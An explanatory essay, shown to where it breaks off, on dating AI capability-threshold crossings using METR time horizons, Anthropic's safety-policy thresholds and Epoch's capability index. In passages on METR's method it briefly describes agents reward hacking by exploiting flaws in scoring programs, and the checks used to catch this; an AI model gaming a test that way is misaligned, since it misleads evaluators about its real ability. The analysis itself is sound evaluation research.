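# Close arrivals at AI capability thresholds: whether they show a shared trend, and how to forecast them

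## Frontier developers, thresholds and crossing dates

The companies that build the most capable AI systems often reach the same measured level of ability within weeks of one another. Such a level is called a capability threshold, and the day a company first reaches it is that company's crossing date. Forecasters and policymakers draw conclusions from how close these dates are, though it is not obvious what the closeness means.

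Suppose three companies pass the same mark on the same test within a month. They may be on one trend, with similar methods and similar rates of improvement, so that any of them could have come first, or the timing may be a coincidence. If they are on one trend, a company's new result is a decent guide to what its rivals will release soon afterwards; otherwise, it is of little use for predicting them. To judge which explanation is more likely, we need to know what the mark was, who chose it, and which day counts as the day each company passed it. Those choices alone can stretch a gap from weeks to months and change which company came first.

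A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or near the highest measured capability at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly qualify in late 2026. Whether other companies qualify depends on the measure used and on how close to the highest capability their models must be.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, running commands, reading the output and choosing what to do next. To do this, a model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it as an agent. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model.

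### Four kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is a score on a benchmark. The benchmark's makers fix the scale, but someone else usually chooses the threshold score, either before or after the results are known. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, gave one in advance, a score of 85% by the end of August 2025 on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in software projects. The best score that August was 75%, as Aaron Staley noted in a comment on a forum thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. A forecaster who names the score in advance can turn out to be wrong, whereas someone who picks it afterwards can choose one that makes the companies look close together or far apart.

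A threshold can also be a task length. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, maintains a page of results called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which gives each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that METR predicts the model will complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Anyone can then choose a time horizon as a threshold, such as a full working day.

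Which developer reaches a threshold first can depend on where the threshold is set. tdo listed 50% horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. METR added these models to its page on April 16, July 20 and August 6, 2025, respectively. By those dates, OpenAI was three months ahead of xAI at a threshold of 1 hour 30 minutes, but xAI was 17 days ahead of OpenAI at 1 hour 45 minutes.

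Some developers set thresholds in their safety policies, as levels of danger that call for stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) these include serious help with making biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Anthropic writes the definitions in advance and judges when it has met them, but it concedes in the policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a threshold has been met. In February Anthropic (2026) had already described pre-set levels as "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because its models had clearly come near some of them and it could not tell whether they had passed.

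Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It will also do so if it comes to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice a baseline pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In March 2025, when Anthropic split its earlier research threshold into two levels, the baseline was the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. The current baseline includes the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant help from AI, which is probably a higher bar.

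By November 2026 this one threshold, at this one company, had several candidate dates:

- **July 15.** In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator found it plausible that Anthropic's models of that day had already crossed. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned the other way, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.
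- **Before November 6.** Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's evidence as showing that the crossing had already happened. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that investigation.
- **November 10.** Anthropic stated in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold. As Zinner reports, it based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

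Anyone comparing Anthropic with a rival on this threshold would first have to decide whose judgment to use and whether expecting to reach the threshold counts as reaching it.

Users have thresholds too, though nobody writes them down beforehand. People find that they can hand a system a piece of work and get it back done, and later they put a date on the change. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, dates such a change in coding agents to November 2025 and quotes the programmer Simon Willison on models tipping "across an invisible capability line". Such dates are imprecise. The same note places OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in November, but OpenAI released it on December 11. One also cannot infer the date from the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR (2026) cautions that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can delegate every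 shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

### Which day counts

Even when the threshold is clearly defined, a crossing has at least three possible dates: when the developer gets a model working and starts using it in-house, when it later releases the model, and when an outside group publishes a test result, if one tests it.

The date a developer first has a model in-house is the closest to when the capability was reached, but outsiders rarely learn it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. For example, Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Six weeks is longer than many of the gaps between developers that people try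 to interpret. Outsiders sometimes get access to internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But METR called that access unprecedented, and the study does not give the public a dated series of internal models for each company.

Release dates are the usual choice for dating a crossing because they are public and exact. Unless qualified, "crossing date" therefore means the day a developer released its first model at or above the threshold. But release dates also depend on business decisions. A company can hold back a finished model for more safety testing, or rush one out because a rival has just launched.

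Outside measurements are published last, after a delay that varies a great deal. For each model, METR uses a small practice set of tasks to choose a scaffold, then runs the model six times on every task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but it usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repair, and staff have to check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. METR can also start before a model is released. METR (2025) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in advance, so the model appeared in METR's log on the day of its release, November 19, 2025.

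METR took much longer to publish results for other models, and such delays can reverse the order in which developers appear to cross a threshold. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, six days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR published its result for Opus 4.5 on December 19 and for Gemini 3 Pro on February 3, 2026. For any threshold that both models reached and neither company had passed before, Google is first by six days on release dates, but Anthropic is first by more than six weeks on publication dates.

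The log also has gaps, which METR acknowledges. METR publishes a time horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in, but its capacity is limited and it does not promise to cover every notable release. It prioritizes evaluations that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. The page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. In September 2026 the newest entry was still from May 8. Such gaps can make a crossing appear later than it was. If GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model above some threshold, a reader who relies on the log will credit the crossing to the next model above it that METR measured.

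METR kept testing stronger models in the meantime, but those tests did not produce a capability level that could be compared with a threshold. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days of access for a few tests of its own. In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test set includes tasks far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

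Published measurements can also change. With its Time Horizon 1.1 release in January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Anthropic would have crossed a five-hour threshold that day without releasing a new model. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modeling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A cut of just over 6% would put Opus 4.5 back under five hours. METR had also re-measured only 14 of its 33 models on the larger suite, so comparisons between older and newer models may mix two sets of tasks.

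### Crossings between releases

A developer improves its methods more or less continuously, but outsiders see the results only when it releases a model. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. For an eight-hour threshold, Anthropic's crossing date is therefore the release date of Opus 4.6. The company could presumably have built an eight-hour model sometime between the two releases, but outsiders can't tell when from the releases alone.

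Statisticians call data interval-censored when an event is known to have fallen between two observations but its exact date is not. The measurement is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, the range of values that the data leave plausible, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model may still have been below eight hours. The crossing may also have happened before the earlier observation, because a developer may release a weaker model when a stronger one is already running in-house.

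An invented example puts these pieces together. Companies A, B and C all pass a ten-hour mark in the same spring.

| Company | Last model below the mark: released | First model above: in internal use | First model above: released | First model above: measurement published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 10 | March 2 | April 20 | May 15 |
| B | March 1 | March 25 | April 5 | June 8 |
| C | February 20 | March 28 | May 2 | May 4 |

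The three companies cross the threshold within about a month of one another whether the crossing is dated by release, internal use or published measurement, but a different company is first each time. B is first by release date, with a spread of 27 days. A is first by internal use, with a spread of 26 days. C is first by published measurement because its testers had early access, and the spread is 35 days.

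The gaps are also small compared with the windows in which each crossing could have happened. Based on release dates, A crossed at some point in the 100 days from January 10 to April 20, while B's window is 35 days and C's is 71. All three windows include the whole of March, so the companies could have reached ten-hour capability on the same day. The release dates are equally consistent with A reaching it in mid-January and C at the end of April, more than three months apart.

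Using the size of the step between two models to narrow a window assumes that the company was improving along a smooth trend, and whether the companies are on a trend at all is part of the question the dates were supposed to settle. For example, suppose A's January model stood at nine and a half hours and its April model at 15. If growth between the two was steady and exponential, the crossing would fall at about January 21, 11 days into the window.

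## Measuring capability by the length of task completed

METR estimates a model's time horizon from how long people take to complete a set of tasks, how often an agent succeeds at them, and a curve that connects the two. The example's step from nine and a half hours to 15 treats the horizon as if it were measured directly. An error in the task times, the success rates or the curve can change the date on which a model appears to pass a given length. Some errors move every developer's date together, though, and leave the gaps between developers about the same.

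### How METR estimates a time horizon

To time how long tasks take people, METR hires contractors skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. A typical task gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. The task's length, or human time, is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For example, if two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the task's length is two hours. If nobody attempts or finishes a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help.

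The tasks take from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Each comes with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, and must be a single piece of work. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

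The agent then attempts every task six times, or typically eight according to METR's research note of March 2026, and each run passes or fails. An agent can also pass by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. METR also checks that the agent had a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The agent's working time doesn't affect the result. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for ten hours.

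Extra runs of the same task add less information than one might expect, because an agent tends to get it right every time or wrong every time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. The precision of a time horizon therefore depends mostly on how many different tasks METR has.

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities:

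p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's passes and failures most likely. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that large families do not dominate.

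The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. At p = 0.8 the odds of success, p/(1 − p), are 4, and the formula makes those odds equal to exp(β(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ h₈₀)). Taking natural logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives:

log₂ h₈₀ = log₂ h₅₀ − ln 4/β

Since ln 4 is about 1.386, the 80% horizon lies 1.386/β halvings below the 50% horizon. (METR's March note writes the curve with natural logarithms throughout, which makes each β 1.44 times as large as the ones here.)

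For GPT-5, tdo listed 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.48 times the second, or 2.454 halvings, so β is about 0.56. In February 2026, METR first reported 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6. The ratio is 13.8, or 3.788 halvings, so β is about 0.37. METR later corrected the 14.5 hours to about 12, for reasons explained below.

A small β means that success falls slowly with task length. On these figures, Opus 4.6 would still have a 41% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, and GPT-5 would have a 36% chance. A small β also makes the choice of success rate matter a great deal when setting a threshold. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold and the 80% horizon two and a half times. Some of the sixfold gain comes from a change of task suite, since METR's January 2026 suite raised GPT-5's 50% horizon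 to 214 minutes. By the original figures, Opus 4.6's horizon was longer than a full working day at 50% success but only just over an hour at 80%.

METR gets its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, and refits the curve. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. Most of the interval's width comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and every agent faces nearly the same tasks. If the suite's long tasks happen to be easy for AI, all the strong models will have higher horizons. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap heavily even when it is fairly clear which model is better.

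METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the best models' horizons against their release dates. The doubling time also determines how far an error in a horizon shifts the estimated date of a threshold crossing. If a horizon estimate is too high by a factor of k, the crossing date on the trend is too early by log₂ k doubling times. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, roughly the latest figure, an estimate that is double the true horizon puts the crossing 3.6 months too early.

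### The task suites

METR's original suite of March 2025 combined HCAST (software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks), RE-Bench (a handful of hard machine learning research problems) and a set of very short software tasks. On that suite, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to cheat on.

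| | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) |
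| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

*50% horizons with 95% confidence intervals, before the correction of March 2026.*

The new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which steepened the trend. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things, but it considers the new suite better overall.

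Changing the task suite was enough to alter which company passed a threshold first. On the March 2025 suite, OpenAI had not reached three hours by late November 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 173 minutes and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 289. On the January suite, GPT-5 scored 214 minutes, which moves OpenAI's three-hour crossing back to August 2025 and very likely puts it ahead of Anthropic.

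METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, and the scaffolds changed with it. On the old tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These estimates are noisy, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o had significantly higher success rates with the old software, probably because its scaffold suited them. On the new tasks, METR ran three models with both the old and new software, and each model's results were almost the same. METR attributes only a small share of the changes in horizons to the software.

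The November 2026 update has much longer tasks and, as Newsroom America reported, more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than January's figure for models since 2024 and shorter than its figure for models since 2023. Because the tasks and periods differ, the new figure is weak evidence of either a speedup or a slowdown. Press accounts of the update also give the original chart's doubling time as four months, which is close to the January figure for models since 2023, but METR's original estimate was seven months.

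### Running out of long tasks

The update had to include longer tasks because the old suite had too few tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the original tasks had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. The January revision helped for a short while. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. But the interval for Opus 4.6 was wide again, running from 5.3 to 66 hours, with an upper end more than five times the estimate.

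Cotra reports that the suite behind that interval had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours (METR's count of 31 is for tasks of eight hours or more). Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% is clear only if the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and for Opus 4.6 it had few longer ones. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of anything METR had tested.

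With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models the change was 5–10%. Nearly all of the fall for Opus 4.6 came from leaving out RE-Bench problems. On one of them Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did, and on three others success rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at optimization problems, which is what these are, rather than that it was trained on the published problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and in simple checks the model did not seem to have memorized them. If METR is right, the public tasks belong in the estimate, but a few more or fewer tasks of that kind would have given quite a different number.

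The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months at the latest doubling time. Someone who wants to be confident that a model has passed a given task length could require the whole interval to lie above it. By that rule, Opus 4.6 had passed five hours, and Opus 4.5 had not quite passed three. Nobody dates crossings by such a strict rule, but it gives an idea of how uncertain a headline such as "AI reaches 12 hours" is.

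On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. A result above 16 hours is still good evidence that a model has passed, say, four hours, but it is poor evidence that the model has passed 20 hours, and even poorer evidence for ranking two models that are both above 16. In April, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In September, METR (2026) used just five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

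Longer tasks raise another problem, which more funding for human testers would not solve. Cotra points out that one person has to do the whole of a one-hour debugging job because each step depends on the last, whereas a team can split a month-long software project into parts. Many projects of several person-months may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If all of them were, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, and measuring a horizon of 1,000 hours rather than 100 would add little information. Cotra doubts that this is true of every project, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A METR colleague has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time that a large team of people would need. Crossing dates on that scale would not be comparable with the existing ones.

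### Doubts about the human times

Nguyen and Fithian cite several earlier critiques of the chart, including Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026). They write that many critics question whether the tasks represent real work, and whether human completion times are measured well and mean the same thing across tasks.

Many of the human times are estimates. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the lengths across the whole suite as experts' estimates. METR checked the accuracy of such estimates on tasks that it later timed, and about 80% fell within a factor of four of the true length. A single person's time is not much better, with 80% within a factor of three, though averaging several people's times reduces the error.

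Errors of this size do not simply cancel out. A task ends up among the longest in the suite partly because it is long and partly because its estimate came out high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. That inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models, which depend most on those tasks. METR's March note has two attempts to measure the effect:

- **A cap on task lengths.** Treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some models stayed above eight hours even so, which suggests that a few wild overestimates are not responsible for the long horizons.
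- **Added noise.** METR made the human times noisier on purpose, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backward to guess what they would be with no noise at all. This cut Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to one of 60%.

Another correction would make crossings earlier. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and people who gave up or got a task wrong would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, which would make crossings one to two months earlier at the latest doubling time. The noise correction would have made the crossing for Opus 4.6 about two months later. Nobody has calculated the combined effect of the two corrections.

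METR's task lengths depend on how fast its human testers work. Its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Faster testers would have produced shorter lengths for the same tasks. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours, and it thinks its times probably overstate what an expert would need. Eight hours on METR's scale therefore represents a newcomer's working day. A threshold based on the working day of an employee who knows the project would be higher on the same scale, and models would cross it later.

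If every human time were wrong by the same factor, every horizon would be wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time would not change. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 4.3 months of progress, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Doubts about human times are therefore a strong reason to question a claim such as "this model passed eight hours in February", but a much weaker reason to question a claim that two companies passed the same mark close together, since both companies' dates would shift.

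One exception, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that more skilled people may have worked on METR's harder tasks. Long tasks would then look too short relative to easy ones, and the chart would understate both the horizons of strong models and how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

### The fitted curve and METR's correction

The correction to Opus 4.6's horizon fixed a mistake in how METR fitted the curve. METR's code looked for the h and β that best matched the results, but it also applied a penalty that grew with the square of β. This common technique, called regularization, is meant to keep estimates from becoming extreme. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, and a flatter curve through those passes falls to 50% at a longer task length, so its 50% horizon came out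 too high. Horizons for weak models tended to come out too low.

METR fixed this on March 3, 2026. The 14.5-hour horizon fell to 11 hours 59 minutes, a drop equal to about one month of progress. The 80% horizon rose, to about 70 minutes judging by other figures in METR's note. With both horizons corrected, β is about 0.41 instead of 0.37.

After finding one mistake, METR looked for other choices that affect the results. The logistic curve turned out to be very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts almost certain success on tasks of about a minute, but agents occasionally fail them, and the curve can only fit those failures by becoming flatter. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the new record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The first-reported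 figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 produce a similar oddity, with GPT-5's curve above Opus 4.6's on tasks shorter than about five minutes.

METR fitted several other curves to the same results. The reasonable ones gave time horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%, and most of them lowered the 50% figure. METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with a single β for all models, which puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours, working back from METR's table. Opus 4.6 therefore passes a ten-hour threshold on METR's official curve but misses it on the curve that predicts best. A single β also helps in comparing companies, because it keeps any two models in the same order at every success rate.

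METR responds that nearly all these alternatives stay within the published intervals. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and concedes that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model. This defense is fair but limited, because the intervals are so wide that it is easy to stay within them. The choice of curve alone could change a horizon quoted to the minute, or reverse a judgment that a model at 11 hours falls short of a 12-hour threshold.

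### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

All of METR's logistic fits assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they replaced log₂ t in the formula with a spline, a flexible function of t whose shape is fitted to the data. All models share this function, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, which may be higher or lower than its length suggests. It draws on item-response theory, which is used in school testing to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together.

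The resulting function is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. So raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their versions on task families they had left out of the fit, and both versions beat METR's single-β curve on all 12 scores used. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2–15 minutes. Some of their estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. METR had also tried splines in March without success. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each model.

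The flat stretch matters for claims about past progress but changes little for claims about the present. If one company passed 5 minutes and another passed 15 in the same season, the second was barely ahead, and a model that "tripled" its horizon in that range improved only slightly. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty back into minutes, and once rescaled, it matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

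The objection could become important again as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue beyond the lengths measured so far, and tasks of a week or a month might bring another flat stretch or a steep one. In other fields, human time can be only weakly related to difficulty, as METR found with video-understanding tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

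A flat stretch would also affect how close together companies appear. Suppose tasks of 40 hours and tasks of 160 hours are about equally difficult for AI. A company that improved slightly would pass every threshold in between with one release, and a rival slightly behind would do the same with its next release. Their crossing dates for 50, 80 and 120 hours would be close together, but all three would be evidence of only one small improvement in ability. On a steep stretch, the same two companies, improving at the same pace, could cross a threshold many months apart.

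## What a common frontier is and how far apart developers are

A single benchmark can make developers look closer together or further apart than they are, so judging the distance between them takes many benchmarks. Developers share a common frontier if results on different benchmarks rise together, the developers improve at similar rates, and the lags between them stay small and stable. A lag is how long after the leader a developer reaches the same level. Any of these conditions could fail. For example, if developers specialized heavily, one might lead in coding and another in math, and each field would have its own frontier.

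### One score from many benchmarks

Checking these conditions requires a scale that covers many benchmarks and several years. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for that paper and employs two of its five authors, but Epoch owns the index.

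The difficulty is that few models have taken the same tests, and each test is useful only for a while, since weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. The index gets around this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Rearranging the formula gives ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D), where s is the score and the left side is the natural logarithm of the odds.

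Suppose two models take two benchmarks, one easy and one hard:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 12% |
| Model B | 73% | 50% |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set both by giving the easy benchmark a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A scored 50% on it, so A's capability is 140. B scored 73%, which has log odds of 1, so B is 1/0.1 = 10 points higher, at 150. B scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its difficulty is also 150. A scored 12% on the hard benchmark, which has log odds of −2, and A is 10 points below its difficulty, so its slope is 2/10 = 0.2.

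A third model tested only on the hard benchmark can go on the same scale. If it scores 73%, its capability is 155, and it should score about 82% on the easy benchmark.

Real scores conflict, so Ho and colleagues looked for the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which also produces a range of plausible values for each model. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Neither version uses release dates or developer names, so any closeness between companies or steady improvement in the results is not built into the method.

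Gaps in percentages can mislead because benchmarks have different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the range, two companies two index points apart would differ by about 4 percentage points on WeirdML and 10 on ARC-AGI.

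A single score also hides differences between models, since two with opposite strengths can score the same. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its field. Developers can train toward particular benchmarks, which makes their models look better than they are. The mix of abilities in the score depends on which benchmarks people have built. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans toward math and reasoning, and point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

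### Do results rise together?

Models that rank high on one benchmark mostly rank high on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, so a model that is good at math is usually good at coding too.

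Some of this agreement among benchmarks only reflects differences in the models' ages. Nearly any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, and Epoch cautions that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. The agreement is probably weaker for close arrivals, which involve models released within a few months of each other.

Another way to look for a general ability is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then the sum that explains the most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance and has positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second is borderline significant, and the rest look like noise. Models that score high on the second component are good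 at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced math. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness."

Ho and colleagues summarize this analysis as finding that two components explain most of the variance. That is fair, but it could make the second component seem bigger than it is. The figure of one half is also uncertain, because Epoch filled in many missing scores from similar cases, which probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

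Ho and colleagues tested the single number more directly by using it to predict each model's score on each benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for) was 0.81. Some of the errors differed by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things.

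It is unclear why one factor explains so much. A single underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may work to improve many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Epoch notes that benchmark scores would look much the same either way, and counts Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the second explanation. If the second explanation is right, benchmark scores will rise together only while developers keep working on all of these abilities.

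WeirdML may already be an exception. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that after reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on three measures concentrated in math and programming, but it found no such change on WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at a WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change.

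### Turning a gap in score into a lag

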